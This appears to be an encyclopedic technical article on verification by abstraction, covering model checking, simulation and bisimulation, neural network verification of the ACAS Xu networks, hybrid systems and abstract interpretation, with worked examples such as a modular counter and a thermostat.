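# Verification by Abstraction for Large Software, Neural Networks and Hybrid Systems

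## Checking every behaviour of a system, and why size prevents it

Verification by abstraction is a group of methods for proving that a program, a neural network or a computer-controlled machine never breaks a stated rule. The proof uses a simplified model of the system, because the system itself has too many possible behaviours to check one by one. Researchers first developed these methods for circuits and programs, and later extended them to machines that combine software with physical motion, and to neural networks.

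### Systems, runs and properties

A transition system consists of a set of states, one or more of which are starting states, and the steps allowed from one state to the next. A state includes everything that can affect what happens next. The state of a lift might include which floor the cabin is at, whether it is moving, whether the doors are open and which call buttons are lit. Closing the doors is a step, and so is a passenger pressing a button. One state often allows several steps, since a passenger might press any of the buttons.

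A run is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows allowed steps. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat every run as infinite; if a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. The reachable set contains every state that appears in some run, and it is usually smaller than the set of all states. For example, an engineer can describe a state in which a lift moves with its doors open, but no run of a well-built lift enters that state.

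Formally, a property is the set of runs that a rule permits, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to that set. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a lift moving with its doors open. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the lift arriving for each person who calls it.

The exact definitions of safety and liveness depend on whether a finite part of a run can prove a violation. Every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, once the cabin has moved with its doors open, nothing that happens afterwards undoes the violation. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. A passenger who has waited an hour may still get the lift, so no finite recording proves a violation. Adding a deadline, as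 in "the lift arrives within two minutes", makes the requirement a safety property, because a longer wait proves a violation.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a program is totally correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and does stop (liveness). A safety proof uses an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof typically uses a quantity that falls as the program makes progress and cannot fall forever. Many safety questions reduce to whether the reachable set contains a bad state.

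### Testing and verification

A tester runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the results. Testing can prove that there is a fault, but it covers only the runs that took place. Verification has to cover every run, including those nobody thought to try.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he knew of exceptions, since testing a function on every input is a proof if it has finitely many inputs. This is seldom practical. A routine that multiplies two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

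When inputs vary continuously, it is impossible to test every one, however long the testing lasts. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, the system could still give a wrong advisory in an untested encounter that falls between two it handled correctly.

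### Programs: the states multiply

The direct way to verify a finite system is to search all the states it can reach. A program begins with the starting states, follows every allowed step, records each new state, and stops when it finds a bad state or no new states remain. This search always ends with the right answer, but the time and memory it needs depend on the number of states, which multiplies as variables and processes are added. Thirty independent on/off variables give 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and a thirty-first doubles the count. A single 32-bit integer has over four billion possible values. Ten processes running side by side, with ten states each, have up to ten billion joint states.

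This growth is called state explosion. In *Model Checking*, their paper for the 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis put the limit of plain enumeration at around a million states. Larger memories have since raised that limit, but one extra on/off variable can cancel the gain from doubling the memory.

Some techniques can check much larger systems without simplifying them. Symbolic model checking, for example, stores a whole set of states as one compact diagram of a logical formula. Researchers used it to check systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later more than 10¹²⁰. Reaching these sizes depends on regularity in the system. Clarke and colleagues note that, for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the variables.

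Bounded model checking looks for violations only within a fixed number of steps. In one circuit with 9,510 memory elements, it found the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. If it finds no violation, a longer run may still contain one. State explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, and a program with no limit on its memory can have infinitely many states, so no algorithm can answer every question about such programs. Emerson puts abstraction first among the strategies for large state spaces.

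### Neural networks: the on/off patterns multiply

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the current case, which in ACAS Xu are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies each of these numbers by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The results feed the following layer, and so on up to the output layer, which usually applies no ReLU. In ACAS Xu, the output is five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

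Training sets a neural network's weights and biases. No engineer writes down the resulting rule, and reading the weights of a large network reveals little about that rule.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the usual verification problem as a pair of conditions, one on the inputs and one on the outputs. The verifier must prove that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second, or find a counterexample. For example, one ACAS Xu requirement is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A run of the network is short, with one step per layer, but verification is difficult because the inputs span a continuous range.

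ReLU neurons make this range hard to handle. Each one is either on, passing its sum along, or off, giving zero. Suppose a network has one input and two ReLU neurons, the first neuron receives the input and the second its negative, and the output adds their results. An input of 3 turns on only the first neuron and an input of −3 turns on only the second, but the output is 3 both times. Within each on/off pattern, the network is a linear formula, so linear programming, a standard and fast method, can settle any question about linear limits on its inputs and outputs. But a network with *n* ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Many may never occur, but a verifier has to establish that too. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so it can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

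There is good reason to think that no method avoids going through the patterns in every case, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one of them would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

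The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, already known to be NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each naming three variables or their negations, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause contains at least one truth. In the network, every variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause the network computes

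1 − max(0, 1 − (sum of the three values)),

which is 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses. For a puzzle of 50 clauses, some input gives an output of 50 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

That argument needs every input to be 0 or 1, but a network takes real numbers. Katz and colleagues added neurons to keep each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the construction still had solutions that match no assignment of true and false. For example, setting every input to one half satisfies the added neurons and every clause, whatever the puzzle. The original proof also used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that a suitable input can always be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts, and their certificate is the on/off pattern, which linear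 programming can check.

The result therefore stands. The same authors also showed that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases can only be zero, one negative value or one positive value. It is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. These results concern the worst case. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that trying both settings for about a tenth of the neurons was enough to determine all the others.

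### Physical systems: infinitely many states

A hybrid system, such as a car engine whose microprocessor regulates the fuel injection, changes continuously over time and also jumps between modes. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses the example of a thermostat with two modes, off and on. It starts in the off mode at 20 degrees, and the temperature falls. The heater may come on once the temperature is below 19 and must come on at 18. The temperature then rises, and the heater may go off above 21 and must go off at 22. A natural safety property is that the temperature always stays between 18 and 22.

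A state of this system is a mode together with a temperature. There are infinitely many temperatures even between 18 and 22 degrees, so a search that records states one by one never finishes. The thermostat also has many runs from its single starting state, because the heater may switch at any moment within the permitted band. An engineer could check the temperature only at every hundredth of a degree, but this is still testing unless a further argument covers the temperatures in between. No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether a given state is reachable.

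### Abstraction and the three verdicts

An abstraction is a simpler model used in verification in place of the original, which is called the concrete system. An abstraction of the thermostat can keep the mode and replace the exact temperature with one of five bands: below 18, 18 to 19, 19 to 21, 21 to 22, and above 22. This gives ten abstract states. The abstraction allows a step from one state to another whenever the thermostat could take that step from some exact temperature in the first. A search starting from "off, 19 to 21" reaches six of the ten states, all between 18 and 22. These six states cover every run of the thermostat, but they also cover behaviour that the real one lacks, such as the temperature staying in the same band forever with the heater off.

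An abstraction of this kind is an over-approximation, which means it allows every behaviour of the concrete system and possibly others. If no behaviour it allows breaks the rule, then no behaviour of the system does either, provided the rule is of a suitable kind. If the abstraction allows a violation, that violation may or may not be possible in the system.

A verifier is sound if it never reports as proved a property that is false of the concrete system. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Exhaustive search of a finite system is sound and complete, but often far too slow to use.

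In practice, a verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, violated or unknown. All three occurred in the early ACAS Xu experiments. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, proved that none of the 42 networks they tried ever outputs "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This took about eight hours in total. Reluplex also found an input that violated a rule on what a network may output after a "weak left" advisory when the vertical separation is large, and the developers planned to retrain that network. It ran out of time while checking whether one network could ever advise a strong turn at large vertical separation.

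Reluplex is complete as a mathematical method, so the last of these results reflects the time limit. It is also sound in theory, but the implementation used floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but could not guarantee that they never affected an answer. A verifier that works on an over-approximation can also return "unknown" even when it finishes quickly. It may report a possible violation that exists only because the abstraction left out too much detail.

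## When a property proved on an abstraction holds of the system

A proof about an abstraction is useful only if it carries over to the concrete system. Whether it does depends on how the abstraction's steps correspond to the system's, and on the kind of property. A small counter illustrates most of the cases. Its states are the numbers 0 to 999. It starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, modulo 1000, so it goes from 998 back to 0. The counter never reaches the bad state, 7, because it visits only even numbers, but a search that records states one by one has to visit all 500 of them before it can stop.

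### Grouping states into blocks

The usual construction divides the concrete states into blocks and treats each block as one abstract state. A block is a starting state of the abstraction if at least one of its members is a starting state of the system. One block can step to another, or to itself, if at least one member of the first can step to a member of the second. Researchers call the result an existential abstraction because both rules require only at least one member to qualify.

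Grouping the counter's states by parity gives two blocks, even and odd. Adding 2 keeps an even number even, including at the jump from 998 to 0, so the even block steps only to itself. The search starts in the even block, reaches no other block and stops. Since 7 is odd, the counter never reaches it and is safe. If the counter ran modulo 999 instead, 998 would step to 1, and the abstraction would have a step from even to odd. The verifier would then correctly raise an alarm, because that counter reaches 7 at its 503rd step.

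Another grouping puts the numbers below 500 in a low block and the rest in a high block. Each block can step to itself and to the other, since 0 steps to 2, 498 to 500, 500 to 502 and 998 to 0. The low block contains both the starting state and 7, so the verifier reports a possible violation before taking any steps. This counterexample is spurious because the system never reaches 7. Both abstractions have two states, but only the parity grouping separates even numbers from odd ones, which the proof requires.

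Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, call the existential abstraction minimal because it has the fewest starting states and steps that a given grouping of states permits. A model with more steps is less precise but still safe to use. Verifiers use such models because computing the minimal abstraction exactly can require a full description of a system too large to describe. Clarke and colleagues built a tool that computes a slightly more permissive model directly from the program text, and used it to verify an arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

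They also extended the parity idea to remainders after division by other numbers. The remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of its parts, so a model that keeps only remainders can still compute the remainder of each result. To verify a 16-bit multiplier, they checked the remainder of its output after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a factor, and their product, 110,880, is larger than the 65,536 possible outputs, so by the Chinese remainder theorem the five remainders determine the output. The checks took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time, but checking the same formulas on the full multiplier was impractical.

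### Why safety carries over

The general condition behind these examples is simulation. An abstract system simulates a concrete one if someone can match concrete states with abstract states so that:

- every concrete starting state matches some abstract starting state;
- whenever a concrete state *s* matches an abstract state *a*, and *s* can step to *t*, then *a* can step to some abstract state that *t* matches;
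- matching states agree on the basic facts that the property mentions.

In an existential abstraction, each concrete state matches the block that contains it. If *s* steps to *t*, then by definition the block of *s* steps to the block of *t*. Simulation is broader because it allows one concrete state to match several abstract states, so it also covers models with overlapping blocks and models that engineers write by hand.

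Safety carries over by induction along a run. Any finite concrete run *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ starts in a state *s*₀ that matches some abstract starting state *a*₀. If *s*ᵢ matches *a*ᵢ and the concrete system steps to *s*ᵢ₊₁, then *a*ᵢ can step to some *a*ᵢ₊₁ that *s*ᵢ₊₁ matches. So some abstract run *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ matches the concrete run state by state. In the low/high abstraction, for example, the run 0, 2, …, 498, 500 becomes 250 visits to the low block followed by one to the high block. If *s*ₖ is bad, *a*ₖ is bad too, and a search of the abstraction will find it. So if the search finds no bad abstract state, the concrete system has no reachable bad state.

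The last step of this argument requires the abstraction to count a block as bad if any of its members is bad. Suppose the forbidden state were 8, which the counter reaches at its fourth step. A verifier that called a block bad only when all its members were bad would find no bad block in the parity abstraction. It would wrongly report the rule as proved, even though every step in its model was correct.

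Grumberg's *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* avoids this error with a stricter requirement. Each state carries labels for the facts that a property can mention, and a grouping is "appropriate" only if all the states in a block carry the same labels. The parity grouping fails this test for the label "is 7", because 5 and 9 share a block with 7. The proof succeeds because the verifier treats the whole odd block as bad, and so proves the stronger rule that the counter is never odd. The grouping passes the test for the label "is odd", because the states in each block are either all odd or all even.

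### Claims that some run exists

The low block can step to itself, so the low/high abstraction has a run that stays below 500 forever. The counter has no such run, because it reaches 500 at its 250th step. A claim that some run exists can therefore be true of an abstraction but false of the system. The induction guarantees an abstract run for every concrete run, but not the reverse.

The temporal logic CTL* can distinguish properties of every run from properties of some run. It has operators for time along a run, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and two quantifiers over runs. A means "on every run from here", and E means "on some run from here". The fragment ACTL* uses only A, and ECTL* uses only E. Both allow negation only in front of basic facts, because negating one quantifier would otherwise express the other. LTL, a widely used logic whose formulas describe single runs and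 must hold on all of them, lies within ACTL*.

Grumberg explains in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* that if the abstraction simulates the system, every ACTL* claim true of the abstraction is also true of the system. Conversely, every ECTL* claim true of the system is true of the abstraction. The proof for ACTL* follows the structure of the formula, and its main case is the quantifier A. Every concrete run has a matching abstract run, so whatever holds on all abstract runs holds on all concrete ones.

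For the counter and its low/high abstraction, this gives:

| Claim | Quantifiers | The counter | The low/high abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is never 7 | A | true | possible violation |
| Every run reaches 500 or above | A | true | false |
| Some run stays below 500 for ever | E | false | true |
| From wherever it is, the counter can get back below 500 | A, then E | true | true |

The last claim is true of both models, but simulation does not justify inferring its truth in one from its truth in the other. Claims of this form are common in practice. For instance, an engineer may want to know that a machine can always return to its reset state.

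If an abstraction is bisimilar to the system, the two satisfy exactly the same CTL* properties, so a violation in the abstraction is also a violation in the system. Two systems are bisimilar if, under a single matching of their states, every step from either state in a matched pair has a counterpart from the other, and every starting state of either system matches a starting state of the other.

The parity abstraction is bisimilar to the counter for claims about odd and even, because every even number steps to an even number. The low/high abstraction is not bisimilar to the counter, because its low block can step to its high block, but the counter can make that step only from 498 or 499, not from 0.

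Bisimulation often allows little simplification. An abstraction that preserved every CTL* claim about being below 500 would need 500 blocks, namely the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on. Numbers in different pairs either lie in different halves or take different numbers of steps to cross into the other half, and CTL* can express that difference. Clarke and colleagues left out most of the proofs about exact abstractions because they found such abstractions unhelpful for reducing complexity.

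### May and must steps

An over-approximation can prove a safety property but cannot establish a violation on its own. An under-approximation allows only behaviours that the concrete system has, so any violation in it is real, but finding none proves nothing about the behaviours it omits. A set of recorded test runs is an under-approximation, and so is a search that stops after 37 steps.

One model can contain both kinds of information if it has two kinds of step. A block *may* step to another if at least one of its members can step to a member of the other, as in an existential abstraction. It *must* step to the other if all its members can. The terms come from modal transition systems, which Larsen and Thomsen developed for writing specifications. An implementation has to provide every must step and is allowed to have any may step.

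In Grumberg's version, each claim is true, false or unknown at each block. A basic fact is true if it holds for all members of the block, false if it holds for none, and otherwise unknown. "Every next state satisfies *p*" is true if *p* is true at every block that the current block may step to, and false if *p* is false at some block that it must step to. "Some next state satisfies *p*" is true if *p* is true at some block that the current block must step to, and false if *p* is false at every block that it may step to. Otherwise, the claim is unknown. If the verifier finds a claim true or false, the claim has the same value in the concrete system.

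The counter shows this when its states are divided into six blocks: {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7}, {8, 9} and everything from 10 to 999. Every member of {0, 1} steps into {2, 3}, and the chain of must steps continues in the same way to {8, 9}. If the rule is that the counter never reaches 8 or 9, the verifier can report a genuine violation without checking the concrete system again. If the rule forbids only 7, the answer is unknown, because {6, 7} contains both a bad state and a good one. That answer is less misleading than the alarm from the low/high abstraction, but it doesn't settle whether the counter reaches 7.

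Must steps are harder to obtain than may steps. The low block has no must step to itself, because 498 leaves the block, and none to the high block, because 0 stays in the low one. Without must steps, the abstraction is too weak to prove even that the counter always has a next state. Dams, Gerth and Grumberg (1997), in *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*, showed that larger, overlapping abstract states help here. Suppose we add a third state, "anywhere", that stands for all the numbers from 0 to 999. Every number in that range steps to a number in the range, so the low block and "anywhere" both have must steps to "anywhere". This proves that the counter has a run that never ends.

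Dams and colleagues proved that any claim in the mu-calculus, a logic more expressive than CTL*, holds of the system if it is proved on a model with both kinds of step. Bisimulation can shrink a model only to a limited extent, but these models can be arbitrarily small because they may establish neither a claim nor its negation. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking*, a 2004 Bell Labs paper, proves that the abstraction frameworks of the time were inherently incomplete for claims that use E. Its remedy lets the verifier replace an abstract state with a set of more precise ones during the proof, much as "anywhere" could be divided into low and high.

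The three verdicts also help with systems made of several components. Grumberg treats each component as an abstraction of the whole system. The component's steps are only may steps, because other components could block them, and facts about the other components are unknown. If checking a claim on one component gives true or false, that verdict holds for the whole system. If the verdict is unknown for every component, the verifier combines only the parts that caused the uncertainty, so it doesn't have to build the full system.

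### Liveness and added loops

ACTL* includes liveness properties, so a liveness proof on an over-approximation is valid for the infinite runs of the concrete system. Such a proof is hard to get because merging states often creates loops, and an abstract run can stay in a loop forever without reaching the good event.

Grumberg describes a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is that the light keeps turning red. If an abstraction merges green and yellow into one state called "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The abstract light can then stay at "go" forever, so the property fails on the abstraction even though the real light always returns to red.

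This problem can be hard to remove. For the counter, "every run reaches 500 or above" is false in the low/high abstraction because of the loop on the low block. Splitting that block in half does not help, because 0 and 2 still share a block. No two of the numbers 0, 2, …, 498 can share a block if the property is to hold in the abstraction. If two of them did, the counter's path from the smaller to the larger would become an abstract path from that block back to itself, entirely below 500, and the abstraction could repeat it for ever. An existential abstraction therefore needs 250 separate blocks for these numbers, one for each state that the counter visits before 500.

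The proof is much shorter if it uses a quantity that decreases. While the counter is below 500, the gap between its value and 500 shrinks by 2 at every step, so the gap cannot stay positive forever. If the abstraction records that each step from low to low reduces this gap, the verifier can rule out staying in the low block forever, and two blocks are again enough.

### Proofs about models with no runs

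A claim about every run of a model is true if the model has no runs. Suppose an engineer mistakenly requires the counter to start at 0 and also at an odd number. No state meets both conditions, so the model has no starting state and therefore no runs. A verifier will correctly prove that this model never reaches 7 and also that it never reaches 0.

A similar problem can arise from a single state with no next step. For example, a lift may start in either of two waiting states. From one it can travel to the passenger, but in the other it is jammed and has no next step. An abstraction that merges the two into "waiting" has a step from "waiting" to "arrived", so every infinite abstract run arrives, even though the jammed lift never does. This does not contradict the transfer theorem, because the theorem concerns infinite runs and the jammed lift has none.

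One solution is to give every stuck state a step to itself. The merged "waiting" state then also has a step to itself, so the misleading proof no longer works. Alpern and Schneider's convention of repeating a program's last state forever has the same effect. Dams and colleagues instead write liveness claims that require a next state to exist until the good event has happened, but simulation alone does not preserve such existence claims from the abstraction to the system.

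For the same reason, a proof that an abstraction never gets stuck does not show that the system never gets stuck. Clarke and colleagues note that the verifier has to prove a stronger claim about progress instead. In a footnote, one of the three considers this the right thing to prove anyway, preferring systems that will do something useful to those that only might.

A proof can also be empty even when the model has many runs. "Every request leads to a grant" is true of a system that never receives a request. Grumberg therefore recommends a "sanity check" that some run contains a request. This existence claim has to be checked on the concrete system or with must steps, because on an over-approximation the request might occur only in a run that the system lacks. One test run of the system that contains a request is enough to establish it.

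The verification of the multiplier needed a check of this kind. Its specification allowed the circuit to signal an overflow instead of giving a product, so a circuit that always signalled an overflow would have passed. Clarke and colleagues added rules for signalling overflow and checked them with another abstraction, which keeps only the number of binary digits in each value. The circuit must not signal an overflow if the two inputs have at most 16 binary digits between them, because the product fits, and it must signal one if they have at least 18. With 17, the digit counts don't determine whether the product fits, so they added no rule for that case. The check took less than a minute.

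### Properties that compare several runs

Secrecy, unlike the properties so far, cannot be stated about runs one at a time or about the choices available at each state. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, define a fact as secret if, for every run of interest, there is another run that looks the same to an observer but in which the fact has the opposite truth value. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the fact is true.

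Suppose a device stores a secret bit and sends one bit to an observer. In the abstraction, the device may send either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is, so the observer learns nothing about the secret. The concrete device always sends the secret bit itself. Each of its runs is also a run of the abstraction, and the abstraction simulates the device, yet the device reveals the secret. Secrecy holds in the abstraction only because of extra runs that the device does not have.

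The preservation theorems do not cover this kind of secrecy, because they apply to logics that cannot express it. Alur and colleagues proved that no mu-calculus formula defines it. Their proof represents a system's possible runs as a tree. Secrecy then requires that every level of the tree contain both a state where the fact is true and one where it is false. The finite-state tree automata that correspond to mu-calculus formulas cannot check this, because it requires comparing distant branches at the same depth.

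They also found a condition under which secrecy does carry over. Everything an observer could see from the concrete system must be possible in the abstraction, and the concrete system must simulate the abstraction. Neither requirement is enough alone. The leaking device fails the second because it cannot send a 1 when the secret is 0, while the abstraction can. Existing tools can check simulation, so the condition gives a practical way to show that an implementation leaks no more than its specification.

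The problem appears whenever developers refine a model, which means replacing a permissive model with a more specific one. Mantel (2001) notes that most standard forms of refinement preserve safety and liveness, but in general they do not preserve information-flow properties, which limit what an observer can learn. Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019), in *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, point out that standard compiler optimisations can also weaken a program's security while preserving the relation between its inputs and outputs. For example, an optimiser might delete an instruction that overwrites a password in memory because no later instruction reads that memory. They propose checking each compilation against security properties stated over several runs at once. Baumann, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement*, still describe the relationship between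 information-flow security and refinement as troubled.

Some properties that compare runs do carry over from the abstraction to the system. One form of robustness requires that any two runs with nearly equal inputs have nearly equal outputs. A verifier can run two copies of the system side by side, treat them as one larger system, and call a state bad if the inputs were close and the outputs are far apart. Robustness is then a safety property of the doubled system, and the induction applies to it. The abstraction must still distinguish bad states from the others. Two numbers in the low block can differ by as much as 499, so knowing that both outputs are low does not show that they are close. The proof may also be difficult because an over-approximation can allow two different outputs for the same input even if the system always gives the same one.

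Another form of robustness requires that every run with a disturbance have some run without it that stays close. Like secrecy, this property requires a second run to exist. An over-approximation may contain a nearby run that the concrete system lacks, so a proof on the abstraction does not show that the system is robust in this sense.

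## Computing with sets of values: abstract interpretation

To verify the counter, someone first had to choose the blocks and work out the steps between them, which is hard for a program with thousands of variables. A tool can instead build the abstraction as it goes, by running the program on descriptions of sets of values. A variable that holds one number in an ordinary run, such as 4, holds a description in an abstract run, such as the interval [2, 6], which means any whole number from 2 to 6. An instruction that adds 10 turns this interval into [12, 16]. At a test, the tool follows both outcomes and tightens the description for each. If *x* is in [5, 15], the branch for *x* > 10 continues with [11, 15] and the other branch with [5, 10]. Where the branches meet again, the tool merges their descriptions into one that covers both.

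One abstract run therefore covers every concrete run whose starting values fit the initial descriptions. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory behind this method in 1977 under the name abstract interpretation.

### Descriptions and the sets they stand for

An abstract domain is the family of descriptions that a tool may use, such as all intervals. Two maps connect descriptions with sets of values. The concretisation map, γ, takes a description to the set it stands for, so γ([2, 6]) = {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The abstraction map, α, takes a set to the most precise description that covers it, so α({1, 4, 9}) = [1, 9]. Applying α and then γ to {1, 4, 9} gives the integers from 1 to 9, six of which were not in the original set.

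One description *I* is at least as precise as another, *J*, if γ(*I*) is contained in γ(*J*). This is written *I* ⊑ *J*. The two maps form a Galois connection if, for every set *S* and every description *I*,

α(*S*) ⊑ *I* exactly when *S* ⊆ γ(*I*).

For intervals, this means [*a*, *b*] covers a set exactly when *a* is at most the set's minimum and *b* is at least its maximum. A tool can therefore compare two pairs of bounds without listing the sets. Blocks of states fit the same scheme, with α picking every block that contains a member of *S* and γ returning all the members of those blocks.

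Some useful domains, such as polygons, have no abstraction map. A disc has no most precise description as a polygon, because cutting a corner off any polygon around the disc gives a tighter one. Such domains still have a concretisation map, and soundness requires only that map.

A domain also needs a description of the empty set, written ⊥, for program points that no run reaches. If *x* is in [0, 5], the branch for *x* > 10 gets ⊥, so the tool can drop that branch.

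### Why sound steps compose, and losses too

Each operation *f* in the program needs an abstract counterpart *g* that works on descriptions. The counterpart is sound if, for every description *a*,

*f*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*g*(*a*)).

The description that *g* returns must include every result that the real operation can produce. For addition, the obvious rule is [*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]. This rule is sound for mathematical integers but not for a 64-bit register, which goes back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues) describes how a verifier in the Linux kernel deals with this. If adding the lower bounds or adding the upper bounds would overflow, the verifier returns the full range from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, which is imprecise but sound.

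Suppose a program applies *f*₁ and then *f*₂, with sound counterparts *g*₁ and *g*₂. Then

*f*₂(*f*₁(γ(*a*))) ⊆ *f*₂(γ(*g*₁(*a*))) ⊆ γ(*g*₂(*g*₁(*a*))).

The first inclusion holds because *g*₁ is sound and because applying *f*₂ to a larger set never removes results. The second holds because *g*₂ is sound. The same argument extends to any number of steps, so a tool's designers can prove each operation sound separately and only once, and the proofs cover every program built from those operations.

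Losses of precision also carry forward, even when every step is as precise as intervals allow. Suppose *b* is 0 or 1 and the program sets *x* = 2*b*. Then *x* is 0 or 2, and the tightest interval, [0, 2], adds only the value 1. If the program then divides by *x* − 1, the actual divisor is −1 or 1, but its interval is [−1, 1], which contains 0. The tool therefore reports a possible division by zero that can never happen. If the program instead multiplies *x* by 50, the result is 0 or 100, but the interval [0, 100] contains 99 values that never occur.

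### A loop worked by hand

Loops are harder to analyze because the number of iterations is not known in advance. For example, a program might set *i* to 0 and add 1 to it as long as *i* < 100. The tool looks for an interval that contains every value *i* can have at the loop head, the point just before the test. It starts with [0, 0], computes the effect of one iteration, and merges the result with the starting value.

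| Round | At the loop head | After the test *i* < 100 | After adding 1 | Merged with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [1, 3] | [0, 3] |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 100 | [0, 99] | [0, 99] | [1, 100] | [0, 100] |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 99] | [1, 100] | [0, 100] |

In round 101 the interval stops growing. It contains the starting value, and another round of the loop produces no value outside it, so it is an invariant. But the analysis took as many rounds as the loop itself, and if the loop had no limit, the interval would grow forever.

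Widening forces the search to end. The tool compares the old interval with the new one and replaces any bound that has moved outwards with infinity. After the first round, the lower bound is still 0 but the upper bound has risen from 0 to 1, so the tool widens the interval to [0, ∞). It then checks this with another round. The test cuts [0, ∞) down to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and merging with the starting value 0 gives [0, 100]. This lies within [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) is an invariant, found in two rounds. However, it is weak, because at the exit, where *i* is at least 100, it gives only [100, ∞).

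Narrowing recovers some of the lost precision. The last round computed [0, 100], and the tool can adopt that interval for the loop head. This is sound because every value at the loop head is either the starting 0 or the result of running the loop body on an earlier value. The last round covered both cases, using an interval that contained all the earlier values. At the exit, *i* is in [0, 100] and at least 100, so it is exactly 100.

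Narrowing does not always work. Suppose the programmer writes the test as *i* ≠ 100, which gives the same behaviour. An interval cannot leave out a single number in its middle, so the test leaves [0, ∞) unchanged, and another round gives [0, ∞) again. Without widening, the search would have found [0, 100], because 100 is then an endpoint that the test can remove. A common remedy is to widen in stages, moving a growing bound to the next number on a list, such as the constants in the program. With 100 on the list, the tool jumps from [0, 0] to [0, 100], which is stable.

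### Relations between variables

Suppose *x* is in [0, 10] and the program sets *y* = *x*. The interval for *y* is also [0, 10], and both intervals are exact. If the program then computes *x* − *y*, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10]. The intervals describe each variable separately, so they also allow *x* = 10 with *y* = 0.

A relational domain describes several variables together. The octagon domain records limits of the form ±*x* ± *y* ≤ *c* for each pair of variables. In two dimensions, these limits enclose a shape with at most eight sides. After the assignment *y* = *x*, an octagon records *x* − *y* ≤ 0 and *y* − *x* ≤ 0, which together prove that *x* − *y* = 0. The polyhedron domain allows any linear inequality over any number of variables, so it can also record facts such as *y* = 2*x* or *z* = *x* + *y*.

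The extra precision takes more memory and computing time. With intervals, memory grows in proportion to the number of variables. With octagons, memory grows with the square of that number and computing time with its cube. Operations on polyhedra can take exponential time. A program with 21,000 variables has about 220 million pairs of variables, and an octagon can hold up to four limits for each pair.

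### Why no single domain suits every program

A domain is complete for an operation *f* if its abstract counterpart *g* satisfies

α(*f*(*S*)) = *g*(α(*S*))

for every set *S*. Abstracting the input before the operation then gives the same description as abstracting the output afterwards. This is a narrower notion than the completeness of a verifier, because it concerns one domain and one operation.

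The domain of signs is complete for multiplication, because the signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product. It is not complete for addition, because a positive number plus a negative one can have either sign. Intervals are complete for adding a constant but not for taking the absolute value. Both numbers in the set {−5, 5} have absolute value 5, but the smallest interval containing them is [−5, 5], and taking absolute values over that interval gives [0, 5].

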